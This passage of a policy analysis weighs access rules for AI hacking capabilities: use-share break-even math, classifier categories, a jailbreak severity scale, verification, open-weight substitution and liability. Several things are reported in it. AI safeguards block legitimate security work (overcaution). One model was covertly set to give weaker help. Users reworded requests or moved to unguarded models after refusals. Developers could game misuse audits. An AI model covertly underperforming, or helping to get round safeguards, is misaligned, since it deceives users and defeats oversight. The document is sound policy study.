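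If 10 percent of the sessions in the exploit-writing audit are harmful, open access breaks even when the average harmful session costs nine times what a legitimate one is worth. If 40 percent are harmful, it breaks even at one and a half times. So if a legitimate session saves a penetration tester $500 of work, the average attack session would have to cost its victims less than $4,500 for open access to have a net benefit, even if the harmful share is only 10 percent.

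### Counting only what the model adds

Both *b* and *h* should measure the difference the model makes, because attackers and defenders have other tools. If a break-in costs a company $1 million, and the model raises attackers' success rate from 10% with existing tools to 12%, *h* is $20,000 per attempt. If a maintainer saves $100 of work with the model but could have saved $80 with a free scanner, *b* is $20.

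The break-even share is then about 0.1 percent. A developer that subtracted what other tools already contribute from the harm but forgot to do the same for the benefit would get about 0.5 percent, five times the correct figure. Developers have an incentive to make this mistake because it makes their products look useful and safe.

If another tool already helps attackers as much, *h* is zero and any share of harmful use is acceptable. Anthropic made roughly this argument about the bypass that led to the June export-control order.

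The argument is weaker when several developers make it at once. If five companies release equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its model gives attackers nothing the other four don't, although attackers are much better off than a week earlier. A regulator could avoid this by comparing all five with the tools that existed before any of them.

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes how its members decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Amazon, for example, looks for "material uplift" beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Other companies write "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum acknowledges that the industry has no agreed definition of these terms.

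Most of the companies' thresholds concern help for people with little hacking skill and generally don't address highly skilled, well-funded groups. Under the formula, a model that lets 1,000 novices each do an extra $10,000 of damage is as harmful as one that lets a single expert group do an extra $10 million. A developer that tests only for help to novices could fail to identify the second model as dangerous.

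### Rare catastrophes

The cost *h* is an average over all harmful uses, so a rare disaster can dominate it. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 harmful uses cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $1 billion. The average is about $101,000. If a legitimate use is worth $100, the break-even share of harmful use is about 0.1 percent. Without the disaster, it would be about 9 percent.

A regulator who studied 1,000 past cases of misuse would have about a 90 percent chance of finding no disaster, and one who found none would set the limit roughly 90 times too high. Even a carefully compiled record of past misuse is therefore a poor guide to *h* for a capability like this. Experts have to estimate the worst cases instead, and when *h* is far larger than *b*, an estimate ten times too low makes the limit about ten times too high.

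Averaging also makes a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000. People who insure their houses don't treat the two as equal, and a cautious regulator would probably set the limit below break-even.

### One figure for a whole model

A single figure for the share of harmful uses across a general-purpose model can hide a very dangerous capability. In the following example, each legitimate use is worth $100.

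| Capability | Uses | Harmful share | Cost of a harmful use | Break-even share | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming | 900,000 | 0.01% | $1,000 | 9.1% | $89.9 million |
| Finding flaws | 99,000 | 1% | $5,000 | 2.0% | $4.9 million |
| Writing exploits | 1,000 | 10% | $500,000 | 0.02% | −$49.9 million |
| Whole model | 1,000,000 | 0.12% | $46,600 | 0.21% | $44.8 million |

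The model as a whole passes, although exploit writing does almost $50 million more harm than good. If a harmful exploit cost $1 million instead of $500,000, the whole model would fail, and a regulator who closed it would give up almost $95 million of benefit from the other two capabilities. In both cases, it is better to restrict exploit writing, which makes up one use in a thousand, and leave the other two open.

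### Anthropic's four categories

Developers already set different rules for different capabilities. After it restored Fable 5, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
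| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing malware, installing patches | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic says the prohibited activities all offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. In the formula's terms, this is a judgement that *h* is very large compared with *b*, not a claim that few defenders do these things. The low-risk category depends more on *q*, because it covers activities where use leans towards defence. Anthropic doesn't publish estimates of any of the three quantities, so outsiders can dispute how it classifies an activity but can't check its reasoning.

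The two middle categories divide flaw-finding by uplift. A flaw that only Fable could find counts as high-risk, and the same flaw becomes low-risk once several rival models can find it. This fits the formula but is awkward to apply, because nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The classifier therefore has to estimate the difficulty from the request and the model's work in progress.

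Anthropic justifies its lenient treatment of ordinary flaw-finding by citing a long-standing view among security experts that published reports of flaws help defenders more than attackers. That view applies to people who report what they find. An intruder who keeps a flaw secret gives defenders nothing, so the argument shows that *b* is large for honest users but not that *q* is small.

### The draft severity scale

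Anthropic has also drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. ("CJS" stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity.) Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
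- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop there and score the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy it is to use. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell today would therefore score CJS-0. Unreliable output also lowers the score. If only some of the attacks a model writes will work and only an expert can tell which, the attacker still has to supply much of the skill.

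Otherwise, assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had produced a new critical flaw in widely used software. This allows for the rare catastrophe that an ordinary average would miss.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, but doesn't say how many. If each level were five times as serious and a harmful use at CJS-1 cost $10,000, the break-even share with *b* at $100 would be about 1 percent at CJS-1, 0.2 percent at CJS-2, 0.04 percent at CJS-3 and 0.008 percent at CJS-4. A single required share of legitimate use therefore could not suit all four levels.

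The scale can't produce such limits by itself because it doesn't measure the benefit to defenders. It also mixes severity with frequency. A public jailbreak scores higher than a secret one mainly because more attackers will use it, which affects *q* more than *h*. That is reasonable for the scale's purpose of deciding how quickly to fix a jailbreak. A regulator using the scale in a use-share test would have to separate severity from frequency to avoid counting the number of attackers twice.

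### Judging the content of a request

The content-based framework from Linder and colleagues tries to estimate the benefit to defenders. Three of its five scales together approximate *h*. "Offensive Risk" covers the harm an attack would cause, "Offensive Action Contribution" measures how much of the attack the model would carry out, and "Technical Complexity" measures how much expertise its help would involve. "Defensive Benefit" corresponds to *b*, and the frequency scale shows how many legitimate users a refusal would affect.

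They illustrate the contribution scale with four requests about the same private Python code. Checking it for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and checking it for common security flaws contributes a little. Asking the model to write exploits for those flaws as well makes the contribution "meaningful", and asking it to find vulnerable computers on the internet and run the exploits against them makes it nearly complete. A user could truthfully call any of the first three requests "security testing", so a rule based on that label would treat them alike.

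Two requests that seem almost identical can differ in risk. Linder and colleagues compare a request to make a script run whenever someone logs in to Windows with one to make software load whenever a Cisco network device starts. MITRE ATT&CK classifies both under the same technique. Their experts rated the Windows request as simple, fairly common and low-risk, and the Cisco request as expert-level, uncommon and riskier, partly because intruders are harder to detect on such devices.

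A developer can combine the ratings into different policies. The strictest example allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* warns that this policy would block many legitimate requests. Linder and colleagues also leave open whether to average the harm over all the attacks a response might support or to use the worst one. That choice could determine whether a developer allows a response that would usually help with petty theft but could occasionally help to shut down a hospital.

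The ratings are expert opinions, and the experts sometimes disagreed. Linder and colleagues think developers should probably base the frequency scale on collected data instead. Their complexity scale measures uplift less directly than Anthropic's capability gain, because it records how skilled the model's help is but not how much the user could have done without it.

Linder and colleagues' advice to disregard a request's stated purpose is compatible with Anthropic's emphasis on authorisation if the developer gets its evidence of authorisation from outside the request, such as from a contract or an identity check. They themselves suggest looser rules for users who have passed stricter checks.

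### Copyright law and the video recorder

American courts have faced a similar question about products that people use to copy films and music, and have mostly avoided setting a required share of lawful use. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), two film studios argued that Sony was liable because customers used its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to record copyrighted television programmes.

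The Court ruled for Sony, holding that a company may sell copying equipment if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". In a survey, 7.3 percent of Betamax use was for recording sports, and the major leagues didn't object. The Court also decided that recording a programme to watch later was generally lawful even without permission, so it said it didn't need to decide how much lawful use was enough. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the justices first voted 5–4 against Sony, and one of them later changed sides.

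A test of capability leaves room for uses that nobody has thought of yet. In *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, the appeals judge Richard Posner (2003) pointed out that people came to use video recorders mainly to watch films they had bought or rented, which opened an enormous new market for the film industry. Measuring the share of legitimate use in 1984 would have missed this, much as an early count of how share options were used would have missed hedging. Even so, Posner thought courts needed "some estimate of the respective magnitudes" of lawful and unlawful use, which is the closest American copyright law came to a use-share test.

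The Supreme Court could have adopted a threshold two years later in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005, opinions reproduced by FindLaw). Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-swapping software. A statistician working for the film and music companies found that nearly 90 percent of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The defendants disputed this figure, which counted available files rather than downloads, but conceded that most downloads were infringing. The film and music companies asked the Court to rule that a product used "principally" for infringement should lose its protection, which would have meant a threshold of about one half.

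The Court declined to set a figure. It ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product to encourage infringement, whatever lawful uses the product has. Grokster and StreamCast had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier file-swapping service that music companies had sued. They had not tried to filter out copyrighted files, and they earned more from advertising as people swapped more of those files.

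Six of the nine justices discussed whether the remaining 10 percent was enough, and they split evenly. Stephen Breyer and two others thought it was, because it was close to the roughly 9 percent of Betamax recording that copyright owners had authorised, and because lawful file-swapping would probably grow. Breyer also worried that a stricter test would make inventors guess how a court would later weigh the uses of their products. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others thought the evidence of lawful use was mostly anecdotal. She added that even a large number of lawful copies might be a tiny share of the total.

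The courts have since put even less weight on the share of lawful use. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' piracy. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that a provider is liable only if it encouraged infringement or offered a service that can't be put to substantial lawful use, so knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough.

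This tolerance makes more sense for copyright than for dangerous AI capabilities. If 90 percent of downloads are unlawful, file-swapping does more good than harm only if an unlawful download does less than a ninth as much harm as a lawful one does good. That is possible, because many people who copy a song for nothing would never have bought it, but the harm from a break-in at a hospital could not be that small. Almost every dual-use capability has substantial lawful uses, so nearly all would pass the test in *Sony*. The test in *Grokster* would cover a developer that advertised to criminals, but not a careful developer whose model was too dangerous to release.

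### Where a share is a useful signal

A use-share test works best for a capability whose harmful uses do moderate and fairly similar amounts of damage. The ratio of *h* to *b* is then roughly constant, so a regulator can set one limit and needs to measure only *q*.

Web scraping, in which a program copies information from many web pages, may be an example. Anthropic leaves it outside its cybersecurity classifiers. Suppose a legitimate scraping job is worth $20 and an abusive one costs the website between $200 and $600. The harm then equals the benefit when between about 3 and 9 percent of jobs are abusive. Access does more good than harm if an audit finds a share below that range, such as 1 percent, and more harm than good if the share is above it, such as 20 percent. The regulator would be unsure only if the result fell within the range. A developer can also track changes in the abusive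 share. If it rises from 1 to 3 percent while the damage per abusive job stays the same, the harm per 1,000 jobs triples.

For capabilities that could cause the most severe harms, no practical audit could show that the share of harmful use is low enough to justify opening access. To show that fewer than 1 in 10 million uses are harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30 million randomly chosen requests without finding a harmful one, and they would misjudge far too many for the result to be reliable. An audit could still find a share high enough to justify closing access.

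Even with moderate harms, passing the test doesn't mean that open access is the best policy. If *b* is $100, *h* is $10,000 and 0.5 percent of 10,000 uses are harmful, about half the break-even share, open access brings a net gain of $495,000. An identity check that put off a fifth of the legitimate users but stopped 95 percent of the harmful uses would raise the gain to $771,000. With a harmful share of 2 percent, open access would lose about $1 million, but access with the check would still gain $684,000. Open access is better than the check only when the harmful share is below about 0.2 percent, so in this example the developer should start checking users well before the harmful share reaches the break-even point.

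## How users and developers respond to a share requirement

No use-share test for AI is in force yet, so the likely responses to one are inferred from the incentives it would create and from how people reacted to the safeguards and verification programmes of 2026.

### Describing work in approved terms

An applicant who knows which uses count as legitimate will describe her work in those terms. Something like this already happens under verification. When the security company Cycode joined Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, its announcement repeated Anthropic's distinction between "prohibited use" and "high-risk dual-use" activities. In a German article for software developers, *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, Cornelißen (2026) advises readers to tell Claude that they own the project and want to defend it, because this works better than a curt request to find flaws.

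In both examples, people honestly describe legitimate work. But an intruder can read the same advice, and a share based on stated purposes would then be a poor measure of actual use. In the earlier example, 1,500 of 5,000 exploit-writing sessions are attacks. If the attackers claim in 1,200 of them to be running an authorised test, the declared harmful share is 6 percent instead of 30.

A developer can limit this by holding users to what they wrote. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, restricts the relaxed safeguards to the uses described in the application and warns that the company may narrow or revoke them. An auditor could also compare a random sample of descriptions with the logs. These checks would cause problems for people whose work changes quickly. A security analyst approved for studying malware may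 suddenly need to test whether an intruder's exploit works on a second server. Applicants would learn to write broader descriptions to be safe, which would give reviewers less information.

### Meeting the target without reducing misuse

If the rule requires 99 percent legitimate use, the developer in this example has to cut the harmful share from 30 percent to 1 percent. It can do all or most of this without stopping any attacks.

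| What the developer does | Harmful cases counted | Total counted | Reported harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,500 sessions | 5,000 sessions | 30% |
| Counts accounts instead of sessions | 60 accounts | 2,000 accounts | 3% |
| Detects only one attack in ten | 150 sessions | 5,000 sessions | 3% |
| Adds 145,000 harmless sessions | 1,500 sessions | 150,000 sessions | 1% |
| Adds the harmless sessions and detects one attack in ten | 150 sessions | 150,000 sessions | 0.1% |

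The harmless sessions could be real. The developer could build the exploit writer into its programming tool and have it test every change a customer makes to a program, which customers might like. To bring *H* harmful uses down to a share *q*, the developer needs *H*/*q* uses in total. With 1,500 harmful uses, it would need 15 million sessions to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is not many for a popular product.

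Harm to legitimate users can also look small when it is measured as a share of all traffic. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it set the model to give weaker help with building advanced AI models, without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert complained in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. That 0.03 percent could include most of the requests such a researcher makes.

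The most worrying response in the table is looking less hard for misuse, because outsiders would see only a higher share of legitimate use. There is no evidence that any developer has done this to raise its share. But developers now get some credit for vigilance when they publish reports on misuse, whereas under a share requirement every case they found would count against their product.

A regulator could limit dilution fairly easily by fixing the unit and the definition in advance, especially if it also excluded sessions that the software starts automatically. But the definition can become outdated. Anthropic's line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding moves whenever rival models improve, so a regulator that froze it for a year would end up counting uses as high-risk by the previous year's standard.

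Someone outside the developer needs to check how well it detects attacks. An independent auditor could draw random sessions and also plant simulated attacks to see how many the developer notices. If the developer catches 120 of 200 planted attacks, its detection rate is 60 percent, and a report of 300 real attacks suggests there were about 500. The auditor would have to pay skilled people to write convincing attacks. Real attackers are probably harder to catch than simulated ones, in which case the actual number is higher than 500.

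### Capabilities with no record

A new capability has no past use to test, so it needs a trial release. Project Glasswing, the closest to such a trial so far, produced good evidence of benefit but almost none about misuse by the public, because Anthropic hand-picked the partners.

A more informative trial would admit ordinary applicants at random. If 1,000 of them used the capability for three months and reviewers who could recognise an attacker found none, the proportion of attackers among such applicants would probably be below 0.3 percent. But if the true proportion were 1 percent, the regulator would give the capability to about ten attackers during the trial. Patient attackers could also behave well until the trial ended.

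A trial is only useful if someone can still act on the result. The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and modify it once the weights are published. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. A delay gives defenders some time, but after it ends, the developer can't withdraw access in response to a bad record of use.

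Without a trial, the regulator has to rely on a forecast, much as the CFTC relied on exchanges' written justifications. This gives an advantage to applicants who are good at writing forecasts. Two developers with equally dangerous models might both predict 98 percent legitimate use, one with a customer survey and a team of economists and the other in a two-page letter. The first would probably do better, even if neither knew the actual share.

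The regulator could track the accuracy of each developer's forecasts and adjust later ones to match. If a developer forecast a harmful share of 2 percent and an audit later found 10, the regulator could multiply the developer's next forecast by five. This rewards accurate forecasts over polished ones, but it helps established companies, since a newcomer has no record. The adjustment also depends on the next model attracting the same sort of people as the last.

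### Who pays for the proof

A developer that must show a high share of legitimate use will prefer customers whose legitimacy is easy to prove, and these will mostly be large organisations. Much of the work in an application is the same however many users it covers. If the paperwork takes 20 hours, that is 16 minutes per user for a team of 75, but ten hours per user for a firm with two testers.

The access programmes of 2026 already place some extra burden on small applicants. Anthropic demands extra documents from small testing firms that lack a recognised credential, and it limits individuals to its lowest tier. Applicants to that tier must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must also use a phishing-resistant login method and can't use long-lived keys at all. A bank's IT department probably does most of this anyway, but a volunteer maintainer has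 to set it up herself.

People without approval lose a good deal. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that the conservative safeguards on the company's general models block most cyber work. Several users have described what this is like:

- Cornelißen recounts the case of an engineer who asked Claude Code to look for simple flaws in his own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He finished it with GLM 5.3. His blog post collected over 500 points on the forum Hacker News.
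- In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, describes how both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused his team's security requests.
- Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff had to submit real attack commands for analysis, and that the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. They used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

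The blogger van de Meer (2026) describes an easier experience in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*. Claude's safeguards interrupted his work in September and a weaker model took over, but he applied for verification and got access the same day. So the burden on an individual can be light, at least for defensive work.

These accounts all come from people who chose to write about their experience, so they can't show how often safeguards block legitimate users, or that small users suffer more often than large ones. Hugging Face is not small, and its size gave it an alternative, since it could run a large model on its own computers. Verification after the fact would have been little help, because Anthropic's target for reviewing even the lowest tier is two days, and the intruder had moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters in a weekend.

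University researchers who have been given access to an AI model may still have to wait for their institution's permission to use it for the intended research. *After the Award* (2026), which examines programmes that give academics free or discounted access to AI models, calls this the "authorization gap". Developers usually count awards of access, so a share of legitimate users based on those counts would include academics who can't yet use the model for their research.

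The best evidence on foreign users is the June export-control order, although it was a ban rather than a share requirement. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports that about 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse it, arguing that it took a tool away from defenders while a Chinese rival filled the gap. Recorded Future's *The Shift* warns multinational companies that a model may be available to one of their teams and closed to another, and advises them to keep alternatives ready. A share rule could have a similar effect without mentioning nationality. For example, if a developer can check an American business register in a minute but a Kenyan one only by letter, Kenyan firms will wait longer.

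Driving away honest users also lowers the measured share of legitimate use. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,500 legitimate sessions in the exploit-writing example come from small users who give up. If the 1,500 attacks continue, the harmful share rises from 30 to 37.5 percent, and the developer may respond by asking for still more proof.

Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular security scans. Maintainers who use it don't have to prove that they can be trusted with a tool that writes exploits, but they get only the scans and still have to find time to fix the problems found. Developers could also agree to accept a single credential, so that a freelance tester would have to prove her identity and experience only once. But if she were wrongly refused, she would lose access to every developer's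 tools, and anyone who stole the credential could use it with all of them.

### Keeping logs to measure misuse

An audit needs stored requests, but some businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode those contracts, and customers couldn't opt out.

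The reason for the rule is sound. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers spread a job over many sessions and accounts, and that thieves sometimes use stolen customer logins. A system that checks each request and immediately discards it can miss both. But banks, hospitals and law firms have their own rules about who may hold or read their data, and many had difficulty using models under the rule.

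OpenAI saw a competitive opening in Anthropic's data retention requirement, and in August it previewed a system that it said would detect misuse across requests without keeping customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. Two weeks later Anthropic announced a system of its own. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away after pushback from businesses. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention.

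Both designs are meant to detect misuse without requiring the developer's staff to read customers' content. In Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse over a rolling period and send any alert to the customer. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, the company receives only the category and severity of an alert, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI's staff can't see the content unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal a suspension.

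Anthropic doesn't charge for its system, but customers who store their own logs pay their cloud provider for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers now also have the larger burden of finding staff to deal with the alerts. A big bank has such staff, but a small clinic may not.

These systems may well catch misuse, but they are worse at measuring it. Someone has to confirm each alert, and if only the customer can read the logs, the customer decides whether its own employees did anything wrong. Suppose an auditor can read 60 percent of sessions and finds that 10 percent of those are harmful, while only customers can read the other 40 percent. The harmful share of all sessions could be anything from 6 to 46 percent. Given who these customers are, the true figure is probably near the bottom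 of that range, but the auditor cannot confirm this without their logs.

An auditor could visit customers, read a random sample of sessions on their premises and take away only the totals. This would preserve most of their privacy. But it would require auditors whom each industry trusts with medical records or privileged legal documents, and it would cost far more per session than reading logs in one place.

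### Moving to open-weight models

If the best hosted models become harder to access, some attackers will probably switch to open-weight models, which no developer monitors. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,500 attack sessions move. The developer's harmful share falls from 30 percent to 12.5 percent (500 of 4,000 sessions). If attackers succeed 12 percent of the time with the hosted model and 11 percent with the open one, total successful attacks fall from 180 to 170, or about 6 percent, even though the developer would report two-thirds fewer attack sessions.

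There is better evidence that legitimate users switch models than that attackers do. Ng's team, Hugging Face and Cornelißen's engineer all had trouble with hosted models, and the last two finished their work on open ones. The evidence on attackers is mixed. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes attackers using hosted tools such as Claude Code and Codex, based on logs that the security firm Cisco Talos collected from the attackers' own machines. But Cornelißen cites the FBI as finding that attackers prefer models without safeguards. No one has shown that a verification programme caused a particular group to switch.

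Attackers who are denied access have alternatives. In November the FBI warned about Artex, free software that can turn any language model into a hacking tool. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that criminals and states were using it widely, and that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Its developer eventually took it down, but copies and a commercial version remained.

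How much attackers lose by moving to open models depends on how good those models are. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two open models with earlier closed ones and puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few such simulations.

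The gap can be shorter or longer than this. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range on targeted bug-finding as Mythos, which Anthropic had announced two months before. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump Mythos Preview made in April.

To find out whether a restriction reduces harm or only moves it, a regulator would have to look outside the developer's own systems, by counting break-ins or examining more machines like those Talos studied. Such evidence arrives late and over-represents careless attackers, who are the ones investigators catch.

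### How long a restriction can last

Once one laboratory has shown that a capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it for less, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma models how this affects access controls. Each actor in the model compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors want it, including many whom the authorities don't trust. The authorities have to stop a growing number of these untrusted actors, and eventually the work may exceed what they can sustain, so a control can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

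Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce and the cost halves every six months. A criminal group willing to pay $12.5 million can afford it after three halvings, or 18 months. If an access rule doubles the group's cost, it buys one more halving, so the group has to wait another six months. In general, a rule that multiplies the cost by *k* buys

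delay = halving time × log₂ *k*.

Even a tenfold increase in cost buys only about 20 months.

The same arithmetic applies to enforcement. If ten untrusted actors want the capability at first and the number doubles every six months, there will be 100 after about 20 months. An agency that can watch only 100 will then be at its limit, and doubling its budget gains it six months. It can keep up for longer if each additional actor costs less to watch, which is why Sytsma recommends methods whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. Automated monitoring by a developer fits that description better than inspecting one workshop at a time.

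This stylised model is useful for illustrating the mechanism, not for predicting dates. For hacking, the cost may also drop suddenly. When a company publishes a capable model's weights, attackers no longer have to reproduce the model and pay only to run it. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the closed models it tested.

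A use-share test would likely be too slow. A three-month trial followed by a one-month audit takes four months, which is the short end of AISI's gap between closed and open models. By the time the regulator had its figure, attackers might have an open model that was just as good. The closed model would then give them no uplift, and restricting it would mainly hold back defenders.

A sensible rule would therefore expire, or at least be reviewed, when an open model matches the restricted capability. The regulator would have to test every important open release, and if a test overrated one, the restriction on the stronger closed model would end too early. A company in another country could also end the restriction by publishing the weights of a model that matches the capability.

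Sytsma advises using the time before the models are widely available to focus on the other things an attacker needs to cause harm, since these may stay scarce afterward. In biology, they could include laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, which suppliers can refuse to sell. Someone breaking into computers needs little more than a target with an unfixed flaw, so in cybersecurity the time is mostly useful for patching.

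## Enforcement after misuse

After an access restriction expires or fails, governments can still punish people who misuse the capability, and a developer can cut off misusers who reach it through the developer's servers. If the threat of punishment deterred almost everyone, nobody would need to measure shares of legitimate use. Economists have studied since the 1980s when such threats are enough and when society also needs rules in advance.

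### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares safety regulation with liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. He argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. These factors differ between someone who misuses an AI model and the developer that supplied it.

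Liability leaves safety decisions to the people who create the risk, so it works best when they know more than officials do. A penetration tester knows whether the client agreed to a test, and a regulator usually doesn't. An intruder also knows whether they have permission but wants to break in anyway, so liability deters them only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. A developer knows more than a regulator about its model and logs, but the government may know more about who is planning attacks. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows that regulation can help when firms underestimate a danger that the regulator knows about.

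The next two conditions weaken liability for malicious users. If victims sue with probability *q*, the harm is *h* and the injurer owns assets worth *y*, the injurer expects to pay *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y*. A hacker who owns $50,000, does $5 million of damage and has a one in ten chance of being sued expects to pay $5,000, a thousandth of the harm. Courts could multiply damages by ten to make up for the hackers who are never sued, but this hacker still couldn't pay more than $50,000.

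A large developer can pay much more, though Shavell notes that even a big firm can do more harm than its assets would cover. Victims know where to find the developer, but may be unable to prove that its model was involved. If three companies' models were equally likely to have written an exploit, each company would have a one-third chance of being responsible, and a court that requires more than 50 percent would hold none of them liable. The court could instead make each company pay a third of the damages, but it would need a good estimate of the probabilities.

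Liability is generally cheaper to administer than checking users in advance, because courts act only after somebody has suffered harm. Checking a million users at $5 each costs $5 million. If 20 of them do harm and each case costs $100,000, the lawsuits cost $2 million. Liability becomes more expensive than checking if tracing an intruder across several countries raises the cost above $250,000 a case.

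Together, these conditions make liability a weak control on malicious users and a better one on developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to AI and concludes that liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could reduce that harm, exempting one from liability encourages that party to do too little to prevent it.

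*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, proposes joint and several liability for negligent users and deployers, the companies that put AI systems into service. The victim could then collect the full damages from either. If a court found the user 90 percent at fault and the deployer 10 percent, but the user had no money, the deployer would pay everything. The experiments suggest that jurors would rarely invent fault for a deployer because it is rich. The study acknowledges that the proposal would be hard on small AI companies.

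The law professor Gabriel Weil would go further, arguing in *Your AI Breaks It?* for strict liability, under which a frontier developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. Courts already apply this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers, but they generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects that the second requirement exempts common activities no matter how dangerous they are. That requirement could be a problem for Weil's proposal, because only a few companies train frontier models but a huge number of people use them.

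A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability works even when people disagree about how likely and how severe the risks are. This is an advantage over a use-share test, which requires a regulator to set a threshold in advance. Under liability, a developer that thinks its critics exaggerate the risks can release the model and pay for the harm if it is wrong. But the argument fails when the harm is larger than the developer could pay for, because other people would bear the rest of the loss.

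### Combining liability with prior rules

Shavell concludes in a companion paper that using both regulation and liability is often best. A regulator can't tell exactly how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. Liability makes the more dangerous firms take more care, but all of them take too little if victims often fail to sue.

Suppose misuse of three developers' models would cause $40 million, $90 million and $250 million of harm, respectively. Without safeguards, each developer faces a 10 percent chance of such misuse, and spending *x* million dollars on safeguards divides that chance by 1 + *x*. For the table, also suppose that victims sue successfully half the time.

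| Rule | Least dangerous firm spends | Middle firm spends | Most dangerous firm spends | Safeguards plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1.00m | $2.00m | $4.00m | $17.0m |
| Standard only | $2.56m | $2.56m | $2.56m | $18.4m |
| Liability only | $0.41m | $1.12m | $2.54m | $18.2m |
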